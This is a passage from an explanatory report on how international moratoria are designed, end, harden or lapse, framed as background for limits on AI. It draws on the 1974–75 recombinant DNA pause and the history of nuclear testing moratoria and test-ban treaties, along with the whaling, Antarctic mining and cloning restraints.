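# How long international technology moratoria last, and whether they become impossible to lift

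## What a moratorium is and the ways it can end

A moratorium is a suspension of a defined activity that its adopters intend to be temporary or conditional. The term began in Roman law as a delay in payment that an emperor granted to debtors, and it now applies to almost any activity that a group agrees to stop for a while. In 1974 biologists paused certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and the pause lasted seven months. Nuclear powers have stopped testing weapons, and a 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is still in force. Governments have also set the world's commercial whale catch at zero and closed Antarctica to mining, and many countries ban cloning a human child.

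Anyone drafting an international limit on AI has to choose how it ends. With the wrong choice, the limit may collapse before it has served its purpose, or it may remain in force after the reason for it has gone because nobody can get enough votes to remove it.

Scholars wrote little about moratoria as a class until Herzog and Parson (2016) compared twelve of them in *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*. They place a moratorium between consenting to an activity and prohibiting it. When a moratorium ends, the activity may resume freely, resume under controls, or be permanently prohibited. A ban is a prohibition with no stated intention of ending, while regulation lets the activity continue under conditions. For example, laboratory rules on how to contain a modified microbe are regulation, a request to hold off the experiment until those rules are written is a moratorium,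 and a law against the experiment, whatever the rules, is a ban.

Ordinary usage is much looser. A British government press release from October 2026, Defra's *80th anniversary of International Whaling Commission*, uses "global ban" in its opening lines and "moratorium" in the minister's quotation for the same measure. Between 1999 and 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. Most observers called this a moratorium, but the EU's official position was that no moratorium had ever existed.

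Arms control specialists use the word in a narrower sense. In *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, 2024), Simon Cleobury defines a moratorium as a state's voluntary suspension of specific military activities. The pledge is politically but not legally binding, and the state can revoke it at any time. This definition covers the pauses in nuclear testing but not the whaling moratorium, which is legally binding under a treaty. Herzog and Parson's broader sense is therefore more useful for comparing cases.

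### Scope, actors and ending conditions

Herzog and Parson describe any moratorium by three design features. One is its scope, the set of activities it suspends. The whaling moratorium, for example, covers commercial hunting but not whaling for research or aboriginal subsistence, and it protects only the large whale species, not small whales or dolphins.

A moratorium involves those who adopt it and those it binds. Sometimes these are the same people, as when a group of scientists agrees to hold off on its own experiments. Such a group can usually enforce the agreement only through persuasion. A government that imposes a moratorium on others can also withhold funding or prosecute.

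The ending condition is the date, event or decision that is supposed to end the suspension. It can be a length of time ("after 10 years"), an outside event (Herzog and Parson's example is a rise in global temperature beyond 2.5 degrees), a decision rule such as a majority vote at an annual meeting, or a combination of these. In a voluntary moratorium, even a precise condition is only a shared expectation, because nobody has the authority to declare it met.

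The debate over solar geoengineering, the reflection of sunlight to cool the Earth, has produced two opposed views on how precise a moratorium's end condition can be when the danger is poorly understood. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* (2023) defends a proposed moratorium with no end date. It would last until research had produced enough knowledge for an informed decision and an adequate framework existed to govern large-scale interventions. The paper argues that nobody can specify those standards in advance, so an open condition is about as good as anyone can get.

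Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* warns that the same openness can prolong a moratorium, because even people who all want good governance may disagree about what counts as enough. Supporters also want different endings. Those who hope the technology is never used will make the moratorium as hard as possible to lift, while those who only want cover for research will ask for a short fixed term.

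The article also claims that people generally come to describe moratoria as stricter than their actual terms. Its two examples are a non-binding 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity and the whaling moratorium, which it says has become "a de facto ban". Two examples are weak evidence for a general rule, and the article's purpose is to argue against adopting a moratorium. The point about vague conditions is better supported because it follows from the wording and doesn't depend on a historical trend.

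### What happens if nobody acts

A moratorium's default rule determines what happens if the parties take no action, and in practice it may matter more than the ending condition. A sunset clause ends a restraint on a set date unless the parties renew it. In 1994, the founders of the World Trade Organization agreed to a five-year moratorium on one kind of complaint about intellectual property, which outlasted that term only because members extended it. A review clause requires or allows the parties to reconsider a restraint but leaves it in force unless they change it. The zero catch limits on whaling, for example, continue until the International Whaling Commission votes for different ones.

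A moratorium with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters secure agreement to extend it, while one with a review clause continues unless its opponents secure agreement to lift it. The side that prefers the default outcome needs only a blocking minority, the smallest group of members whose opposition prevents a change.

The two clauses are easy to confuse. In the terms used here, the Antarctic mining prohibition is a ban with a review clause, but Herzog and Parson call it a fifty-year moratorium. By their own account, the treaty allows the parties to hold a review conference after fifty years. If nobody asks for one, mining stays forbidden.

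A sunset clause doesn't guarantee that a moratorium will end, either. By 2015 the trade organization's members had repeatedly extended their five-year moratorium, and Herzog and Parson say they did so without substantive discussion.

### The possible outcomes

The best-known way for a moratorium to end well is for the parties to lift it and replace it with controls, as the biologists did in 1975. Restrictions can return after a moratorium is lifted. Influenza researchers who had voluntarily paused work on making viruses more transmissible ended the pause in January 2013, but in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government suspended funding for a broader class of such studies.

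A moratorium can also lapse, meaning it ends through expiry, abandonment or breach without an agreed replacement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped nuclear testing in 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but resumed in 1961 with the talks stalled. Other moratoria continue because they are renewed, like the one on trade complaints, or because nobody has ended them, like the present national pauses on nuclear testing.

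A moratorium hardens when it changes from temporary to permanent or from voluntary to binding. A clear example is the moratorium on dumping low-level radioactive waste at sea. The parties to the London Convention, a treaty on marine pollution, adopted it in 1983 as a voluntary measure until experts could report on the risks in 1985. The experts reached no conclusion, the parties extended the moratorium indefinitely, and in 1993 they turned it into a ban.

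Finally, a restraint may stay formally in force while the most determined parties carry on. Some do so through exit, which lawfully frees one party from a restraint that continues for the others. The whaling convention lets any government opt out of a decision by objecting within ninety days, and Norway hunts commercially on that basis. Others use an exception, as Japan did when it killed whales for years under the exception for research. Russia dumped hundreds of tons of radioactive waste in the Sea of Japan in October 1993, and its environment minister replied to complaints that the moratorium on such dumping was voluntary and that Russia had never joined it. Evasion can therefore be widespread even when a court would find very few breaches.

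These outcomes can follow one another. Within ten years the dumping moratorium was extended, evaded and hardened.

### When a long life is a sign of trouble

A restraint has ossified when its own condition for ending has been met, or most of those it binds want it changed, but it survives because the rules don't provide a workable way to end or change it.

A moratorium does not pass either test just by lasting a long time. It may last because the reason for it still holds, or because few states want to do what it forbids. The Antarctic Treaty's ban on new territorial claims has held since 1959, and Herzog and Parson credit it with decades of scientific cooperation. On nuclear testing, they suggest that states' interest may be declining, since governments can now use newer methods to stay confident in their weapons without exploding any. Cleobury argues in his RSIS paper that duration strengthens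 a pause on testing, because breaking it becomes more politically damaging the longer states have kept it.

Both tests can be hard to apply. The first needs a condition clear enough to tell whether it has been met. The International Whaling Commission's 1982 decision called for a reassessment based on a scientific report due in 1990. The report found that some stocks could sustain hunting under quotas. The Commission met the condition if it was only to reassess the moratorium, but not if it was to lift the moratorium once the science allowed.

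A moratorium can also end by being replaced with a ban. President Clinton extended the American pause on nuclear testing until the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty entered into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states. According to *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, 35 of them have ratified it. The United States is among the nine that have not, so it is helping to prevent its own condition from being met. If the treaty did enter into force, a ban would replace the American pledge, and no country would be free to test.

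Voting rules help in applying the second test. The whaling commission has 89 member governments (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*) and needs a three-quarters majority to change catch limits. If every member voted, 67 would have to agree, and 23 could block the change. A majority of 45 to 66 governments could therefore want to lift the moratorium and still fail.

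The same threshold also blocks countries that want more protection for whales. At the commission's meeting in Hobart, which ended on October 2, 2026, a majority supported a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, but the proposal fell four votes short of three quarters, the German news agency dpa's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart* reported. On the last day, Grenada withdrew a resolution that would have opened a path back to commercial whaling, so there is no similar vote count for it.

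Votes are imperfect evidence of what the countries bound by a moratorium want. Many members of the commission have no whalers to restrain. Many opponents of whaling joined before the 1982 decision, and critics have long accused Japan of using aid to recruit small states to the pro-whaling side. The second test can therefore give one answer for a majority of members and another for a majority of whaling nations.

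### Why the parties stopped

Herzog and Parson sort moratoria into three types by purpose. A risk-management moratorium buys time to assess and control an uncertain danger, and the biologists' pause of 1974 is their clearest example of success. People support a principled-conflict moratorium because they think the activity is wrong whatever its risks. They would usually prefer a ban but lack the votes or authority for one. A bargaining moratorium lets parties negotiate without anyone gaining an advantage while they talk, as when the nuclear powers stopped testing during treaty negotiations.

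A moratorium's type affects how it can end. A reassuring scientific report can remove the reason for a risk-management moratorium, but it gives someone who objects to killing whales on principle no reason to change their mind. Moratoria often mix types. Those on whaling and cloning combine worries about risk with objections of principle, and the one on Antarctic mining has elements of all three types.

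### The five main cases

The five restraints below differ in ways that limit the comparison. Those on cloning are mostly national laws, so there is no single international agreement to lift or renew. Whaling and mining technology existed long before the restraints. Governments voted to stop whaling when it was a working industry, but they forbade mining in Antarctica before any company had begun. Only recombinant DNA and cloning were new techniques when they were restricted.

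The pauses in nuclear testing are the least settled. The last nuclear test by any country was North Korea's in 2017 (Коммерсантъ, *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*), but in late 2025 both the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

| Case | Start | Legal form | Stated ending condition | Present status |
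|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | July 1974 | Voluntary appeal by a committee of scientists | Better evaluation of the hazards, or adequate methods to stop the molecules spreading | Ended in February 1975; most of the work resumed under safety rules |
| Nuclear testing | 1958 (first pause); early 1990s (present pauses) | National political pledges; binding partial ban of 1963; full ban of 1996, not in force | For the present US pledge, entry into force of the full ban | First pause lapsed in 1961; present pledges hold, under threat since late 2025 |
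| Commercial whaling | Adopted 1982, in effect 1986 | Zero catch limits under the 1946 whaling convention, with a right to object | Reassessment after a scientific report due in 1990 | In force after the Hobart meeting of 2026; Norway, Iceland and Japan still hunt commercially |
| Antarctic mining | Voluntary pause from the 1970s; binding protocol of 1991 | Protocol to the Antarctic Treaty | None; the parties may hold a review conference after fifty years | In force; the fifty years run into the 2040s |
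| Human reproductive cloning | 1997, after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | Mostly national laws; in the United States, a bar on federal funding and voluntary pledges | Varies; a US bill of 1997 proposed five years, while outright bans have none | In place, on terms that differ by country |

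## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974–75

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting up DNA from different sources and joining the pieces. When they put it into a bacterium, the bacterium copies it with each division, so a laboratory can grow as much of the DNA as it needs.

*Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010) describes several sources of concern about this work. The earliest was a 1971 plan by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his student Janet Mertz to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that can turn human cells in culture malignant, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Microbiologists who heard of the plan objected, and Berg dropped it in early 1972.

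### From the first letter to Asilomar

In June 1973 about 130 scientists attended the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a closed research meeting. Herbert Boyer described how a new enzyme could help build plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. One listener said that they could now "put together any DNAs we want to". The next morning those still present agreed to ask the US National Academy of Sciences for a committee to study the hazards. Their letter appeared in *Science* that September.

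The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. According to Time's *Doomsday*, he thought the committee came none too soon, because other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

The committee met for one day in April 1974 and published its appeal on July 26. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore, James Watson and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment voluntarily:

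- Type 1 was the construction of new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with those combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2 was the joining of DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

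Committee members disagreed about the danger of joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, so they asked only that such plans be "carefully weighed".

The letter stated the ending condition in two ways. Near the start, the deferral was to last until the hazards "have been better evaluated or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". At the end, it was to last until "attempts have been made to evaluate the hazards" and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions". The second version is easier to satisfy because it requires attempts to evaluate the hazards, not results. Neither version set a date or named anyone to judge whether scientists had met the condition, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

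About 150 people attended that meeting, held at Asilomar on the California coast from February 24 to 27, 1975. They agreed that most of the work should go ahead under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) matched four levels of risk with four levels of precaution. Minimal-risk work needed little more than lab coats, disinfectant and a rule against eating in the laboratory. High-risk work needed air locks, showers on leaving and treated exhaust air. Moderate- and high-risk work also required bacteria and carrier molecules that were less able to multiply outside the laboratory.

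| Experiment | Letter of July 1974 | Asilomar statement of 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding antibiotic resistance | Deferred if the resistance was new to the bacteria | Allowed; moderate or high containment if it extended the resistance of a human pathogen |
| Cloning toxin genes | Deferred if the bacteria did not already make the toxin | Deferred |
| Joining animal-virus DNA to bacterial DNA | Deferred | Mostly allowed, under moderate containment with weakened bacteria |
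| Cloning DNA from warm-blooded animals | To be "carefully weighed" | Allowed, under moderate containment with weakened bacteria |
| Cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms | Not a separate category | Deferred |
| Growing more than 10 litres of culture that could make harmful products | Not mentioned | Deferred |

The Asilomar conference lifted the pause but tightened the limits on some work. In 1974, biologists who wanted to clone mammalian DNA only had to consider the experiment carefully first, but after February 1975 they needed to use weakened bacteria that nobody had finished breeding.

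The usual figure of seven months may not apply to every experiment. The conference ended the general deferral, and its organisers told scientists to use the conference statement as a guide until national rules existed. Yet Peterson writes that experiments resumed after the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, adopted guidelines in mid-1976. Both dates may be right for different experiments, since some needed only ordinary precautions and others had to wait for new strains or facilities.

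### Why it ended so soon

Scientists had not clearly met the letter's stricter condition by February 1975. Berg and colleagues admitted in the Asilomar statement that evaluating the hazards had proved "extremely difficult", and that they knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survived outside. Laboratories already handled infectious agents and tumour viruses, so scientists had adequate methods of physical containment for some experiments. They had a promising plan for the others, and together the methods and the plan satisfied the letter's looser wording.

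The meeting the committee had asked for explains the date better than any advance in knowledge. It brought together the people who had stopped work, and its agenda included whether to start again. The outcome was not certain, though. Peterson reports that the organisers were wary of holding votes because they did not know how the votes would go, until Sydney Brenner, a British biologist and one of the organisers, forced the issue.

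Containment gave the scientists an option to vote for besides stopping or carrying on. Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match. Brenner suggested breeding bacteria that could not live outside the laboratory, which scientists could do without performing any of the deferred experiments. If developing containment had required those experiments, the pause could easily have prevented the work needed to end it.

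Scientists were also eager to get back to work. Alexander Capron, who attended, told Michigan Public (2025) that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". According to Peterson, some resisted calling any experiment hazardous in case the moratorium turned into a permanent ban. Their eagerness explains why they wanted the pause to end, but not why they accepted burdensome rules in exchange.

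Fear of legislation helps explain why the scientists adopted rules, but not why they resumed the research, since a longer moratorium would have reassured legislators at least as well. Berg remembered one scientist warning that if they did nothing, the public would turn against them and the government would interfere, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*. A law professor told the meeting that scientists could be liable for harm and that the Department of Labor could regulate their laboratories.

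The small size of the field probably mattered more at the start of the pause than at its end. The organisers could fill the conference largely from their own networks, and one company enclosed a notice with its DNA-cutting enzymes telling customers not to use them for the deferred experiments. But a small group can prolong a pause as easily as end one, and this group was about to grow. The committee went public partly because it expected the technique to attract many newcomers.

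All five causes were present at once, so this case alone is not enough to rank them. It does show that scientists can adopt a pause with no legal force and replace it with controls within a year. But it is not evidence that such a pause would last a decade, or that it would hold against companies with products to sell, since commercial interest was only starting in 1975. MIRI's *New report* (2015) set out to examine the pause as a model for AI. Comparisons with other pauses, such as those on influenza research, are needed before anyone treats it as one.

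### Graded controls and their loosening

NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA first met as the Asilomar conference was ending. The draft it produced in summer 1975 was so much weaker than the Asilomar recommendations that Berg objected, and 48 biologists signed a joint protest. The committee tightened the draft in December. By then its chairman was warning that scientists were "close to mutiny" over the wait.

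NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They gave each experiment two ratings, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The physical rating ran from P1, standard laboratory practice, to P4, with air locks and protective clothing. The biological rating ran from EK1, for the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. An EK2 strain had to be weak enough that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

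The guidelines were binding only on NIH's own staff and the researchers it funded, who made up most of the field. Other federal research agencies also adopted them. Most private biotechnology firms did too, because they wanted to avoid the stricter bills before Congress, none of which passed.

Evidence against the worst fears came quickly. Scientists reviewed the experiments at workshops in 1977 and 1978 and generally concluded that new "super pathogens" would not appear. Tests of the weakened strains supported this. NIH had started revising the guidelines within months of issuing them, but the revisions went slowly. The 1976 guidelines allowed for amendment, according to the National Library of Medicine, but the philosopher LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, blames their drafting for the delay. In his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, then the director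 of NIH, he argues that they had no clear process for timely revision, so proposals to change them could look like violations.

By early 1979 Maxine Singer, who had helped to start the process at the Gordon Conference, was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. For a time the guidelines were somewhat slow to change, because the evidence had moved faster than the procedure for revising them. Fredrickson himself writes that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The rules limited the experiments that scientists needed to learn which restrictions were unnecessary.

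The deadlock ended when NIH enlarged the committee, gave about a third of its seats to non-scientists, and began to relax the rules faster. In 1980 and 1981 some of Asilomar's own organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson instead kept the committee and relaxed the rules further. Walters writes that by about 1982 local institutions handled what little oversight remained. He estimates that the episode set the research back two or three years at most. He helped run the system, so he is not a neutral judge, but even his estimate is several times the length of the pause.

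### Dissent and the questions left out

Some scientists thought the pause ended too early. Andrew Lewis, a government virologist who had refused to send his hybrid viruses to laboratories without proper containment, wrote a minority report at Asilomar. He wanted more data before any recombinant DNA work went ahead. Others thought there had been no need to stop. Watson had signed the 1974 letter, but at Asilomar he heckled that nobody could measure the risks. Cobb (2025) says in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that Watson wanted everyone to get on with their experiments.

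The later record supports Watson's view of the size of the danger. Herzog and Parson found no hazardous incident from laboratory research on recombinant DNA, after millions of experiments. That does not make Lewis's caution in 1975 unreasonable, because nobody had the data then. The early experiments took place under containment, so their safety is weak evidence of what would have happened without it. The safe record after NIH relaxed the rules is better evidence.

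Another complaint is that insiders chose too narrow a question, discussing how to do the research safely but not whether to do it or what people might use it for. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist and member of the radical group Science for the People, but he could not come, and they turned down the junior colleague he suggested. Susan Wright, a historian of the period, argues that the exclusions had a purpose. *Spineless again*, by the campaign group Biosafety Now, quotes an email in which she calls the conference a political event, designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would write voluntary rules. On her account, the organisers had to keep future military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda.

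According to Peterson, the organisers feared that arguments about society would derail the safety rules and leave the matter to Congress, which might impose sweeping restrictions that would be hard to change later. Walters concedes that the invitation list was narrow but thinks the achievement matters more. NIH later brought in outsiders through public hearings and an advisory panel that included ethicists, students and a judge. However, Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that scientific self-regulation of this kind may win public acquiescence at first but breeds distrust in the long run.

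The fiftieth anniversary meeting, held at Asilomar in February 2025, had a broader agenda. About 300 people from six continents discussed biological weapons, AI, synthetic cells, the release of modified organisms and public involvement. Cobb, who took part, reports that they could not agree on even one position document per theme. Instead they published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only about a tenth of those present. He notes that the 1975 participants had one limited aim and could reach it by a vote. The pause probably ended quickly partly because the 1975 meeting had the narrow focus that critics object to.

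Leaving out misuse is harder to defend. Berg admitted late in life, "We didn't discuss biological warfare", and Baltimore said they had naively believed in a treaty that everyone obeyed. Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*, quotes both men and calls this wishful thinking. Baltimore may also have misremembered. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, he remarked at a meeting soon after Asilomar that an international treaty would be a good idea. A US arms control official then called to tell him that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered new weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the convention came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after the conference.

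### Whether everyone complied

The National Library of Medicine says that scientists "universally observed" the pause, and Herzog and Parson agree that all researchers complied. However, Herzog and Parson rely on the recollections of Berg, who had led the appeal, and nobody inspected laboratories.

For open academic research, the claim is still plausible. A scientist who did a deferred experiment could not have published it without revealing the breach, and would have risked losing the goodwill of the people who supplied materials and reviewed grants. In Britain, the Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments. Later, under the guidelines, NIH caught Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried recombinant DNA on two patients abroad in 1980 without permission, and penalised him through his grants.

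The appeal addressed the whole world, but the evidence of compliance comes mostly from the West. *The Curious Incident* reports that the Soviet Union had launched FERMENT, a programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA, before Asilomar. Cobb adds that members of the Soviet delegation to Asilomar were involved in the secret weapons work. According to *Nuclear blindness*, one mission of Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm, was to improve weapons through genetic engineering.

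Much of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat staff, and even its managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, according to a study from the National Defense University. A programme's start date also does not prove that its scientists carried out Type 1 or Type 2 experiments between July 1974 and February 1975, since they may not yet have been able to. But the pause included no way to detect such work, and scientists in a secret military programme had little to fear from foreign colleagues' disapproval.

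## Nuclear test bans and moratoria since 1958

A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a laboratory experiment because it shakes the ground and, in the open air, spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect. States that agree to stop testing can therefore monitor each other in a way that the biologists of 1974 could not, although small underground explosions are still hard to detect.

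The American, Soviet and British testing moratorium that began in 1958 ended in 1961. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which allows underground tests, is still in force. The national moratoria of the early 1990s have mostly held for about thirty years, although the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which was meant to replace them, has never taken effect.

The number of tests changed sharply with each restraint. The counts below are approximate and treat devices fired together as one test.

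| Period | Restraint | Tests | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–58 | None until the last two months | About 300 | 21 |
| 1959–60 | Three-power moratorium | 3, all French | 1.5 |
| 1961–63 | Moratorium collapses; partial treaty takes effect in October 1963 | About 300 | 100 |
| 1964–92 | Partial treaty | About 1,430 | 49 |
| 1993–96 | Partial treaty and national moratoria | 13, by China and France | 3 |
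| 1997–2026 | Partial treaty, national moratoria and a full treaty not in force | 10, by India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0.3 |

### The moratorium of 1958–61

By the late 1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests had led to worldwide calls for a ban. The Soviet government announced in March 1958 that it would stop testing, when it had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. The Americans and British went ahead with their tests, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September.

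President Eisenhower had meanwhile offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, and to renew the pledge each year if the talks made progress. Negotiations opened in Geneva on October 31, 1958, and all three countries stopped testing after two more Soviet tests in early November. They had hurried to finish their planned tests first, so more than a third of all nuclear explosions up to then took place in 1958.

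This was a bargaining moratorium that depended on the talks, which stalled over inspection. American experts doubted that instruments could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet government saw such visits as a cover for spying. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower let the American pledge expire and announced that the United States was free to test but would give notice first. The Soviet government said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did.

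France, which had never joined the moratorium, exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Soviet officials could then complain that a member of the Western alliance was testing while they held back. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. Herzog and Parson attribute the end of the moratorium to rising tensions and the French test.

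The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on September 1, 1961, during the Berlin crisis and about a day after announcing that it would. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told his weapons scientists of the decision in July, and they carried out about 59 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet test and in the atmosphere in April 1962. There were about 178 tests that year, more than in any other.

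Cleobury argues in his RSIS paper that other countries would notice a nuclear test but might not notice a government secretly preparing to test while its pledge was still in force. That weakness of moratoria fits these events, since the Soviet Union had a large series of tests ready when it resumed and the United States did not.

The moratorium may still have helped produce the treaty of 1963. Herzog and Parson argue that such pauses signal cooperation and show that stopping is practical. The timing only modestly supports their argument, because the treaty came two years after the moratorium collapsed, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both sides a stronger reason to agree on something.

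### The partial treaty of 1963

The negotiators reached agreement in 1963 by leaving out most underground tests, which they could not agree how to verify. The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them without sending inspectors. It allows underground tests unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders.

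The treaty has no end date. A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but none has. Some American and Soviet underground tests leaked debris across borders, which the treaty forbids. The two governments exchanged complaints but remained in the treaty.

The treaty has lasted mainly because it required little of the countries it bound. Testing underground was slower and more expensive, but it still let them develop new warheads. They tested more often after the treaty than they had on average before 1959, although that earlier average includes years when only one or two countries had the bomb. Roughly 70 per cent of all nuclear tests have taken place since the treaty came into force.

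The treaty also banned the tests that worried the public most. According to *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, protests about the health and environmental effects of testing led to the ban on above-ground tests. A leader who resumed them would have exposed the country's own population to fallout and gained little that an underground test could not provide.

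France and China did not sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, and no country has done so since. Countries with no obligation under the treaty have therefore also refrained from atmospheric testing, although France and China had both learned to test underground by the time they stopped.

Attempts to extend the treaty to underground tests failed. Over the next fifteen years, countries agreed only to limit the size of tests, as in a 1974 US–Soviet treaty that capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. In January 1991, parties that wanted a complete ban held a conference to amend the 1963 treaty. Any amendment, whether it weakened or strengthened the treaty, needed the consent of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain were opposed.

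### The national moratoria of the 1990s

The change came from domestic politics and the end of the Cold War. A movement against testing had grown in the Soviet Union, and radiation leaks from a test in 1989 brought more protests. In the last Soviet test, in the Arctic on October 24, 1990, scientists set off eight charges with a combined yield of 70 kilotons, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026). In August 1991 the authorities closed the main test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where they had conducted 456 tests.

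The Soviet Union declared a testing moratorium in 1991, and France followed in 1992 under pressure from domestic protesters and a growing Green Party. Herzog and Parson write that the French decision influenced the US Congress, which stopped American tests until at least July 1993 and set conditions for resuming them. Britain tested at the American site in Nevada, so the American moratorium stopped British tests as well. During negotiations for a test ban treaty, President Clinton pledged to continue the American moratorium until the treaty entered into force.

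As in 1958, the nuclear powers had stopped testing to help negotiations along. This time the talks produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, including underground ones, whether for weapons or peaceful purposes. The five original nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) take this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. They may still do "subcritical" experiments, which use nuclear material without starting such a reaction.

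The negotiations took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body where every member has to agree. They ended in August 1996 without unanimity, mainly because India objected. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly instead, which adopted it on September 10 by 158 votes to 3 (*The CTBT at 30*, Arms Control Association, 2026). The Arms Control Association is an American group that campaigns for arms treaties.

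### The 44-state rule

Supporters could adopt the treaty over India's objection, but they could not bring it into force without India's ratification. The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and, according to International Atomic Energy Agency records, had nuclear reactors. The list was meant to ensure that no country able to build a bomb would be free to test while the others were bound. It gave each of the 44 a veto, including India, which was listed against its will.

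By autumn 2026, nine of them were missing:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

Support elsewhere is close to universal. Lederer reports that Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the total to 179, and that 188 states have signed. But ratifications by other states cannot replace a missing one from a state on the list. If the treaty had needed, say, 60 ratifications from any countries, it would long ago have become binding on the states that joined, though not on those that stayed out.

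Because the treaty has not entered into force, nobody can demand an on-site inspection, and the condition for ending the American moratorium remains unmet. Stalled negotiations had removed the main reason for the earlier pause in 1961, but after negotiations ended in 1996, the unfinished ratification process gave governments a reason to keep waiting.

Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to run the treaty, told Kommersant that a country that signs already commits itself to the treaty's aims, and so to not testing, even before the treaty is in force. A signature without ratification is still a weaker commitment than a treaty in force. Russia has shown that a government can withdraw its ratification and keep its signature without conducting a test.

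### Tests after the moratoria began

France resumed testing in September 1995 and conducted six tests in the South Pacific before stopping in January 1996. Herzog and Parson say that it reinstated its moratorium after international protests, which they take as evidence that a state harms itself by breaking a pledge. However, President Chirac had announced at the outset that France would carry out a final series of up to eight tests and then sign the test ban treaty. The protests may have shortened the series, but they didn't prevent it. China had never joined the pause and kept testing until July 1996, when it declared its own moratorium.

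India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and Pakistan followed within three weeks, the best example since the Cold War of one country's tests setting off another's. Neither had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so neither broke a commitment under it. Both faced sanctions, then declared moratoria and have kept them.

North Korea, which has no moratorium, tested six times between 2006 and 2017, and the UN Security Council responded with increasingly severe sanctions. The other nuclear states kept to their pledges. They had little military reason to test in response, unlike Pakistan, which had an urgent reason to respond to India's tests.

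Floyd counted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature in 1996 and fewer than a dozen since (*Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, Associated Press, 2026). But the number had already fallen from dozens a year in the 1980s to one in 1993, so the treaty can explain why testing stayed rare but not why it declined.

### Why states have held back

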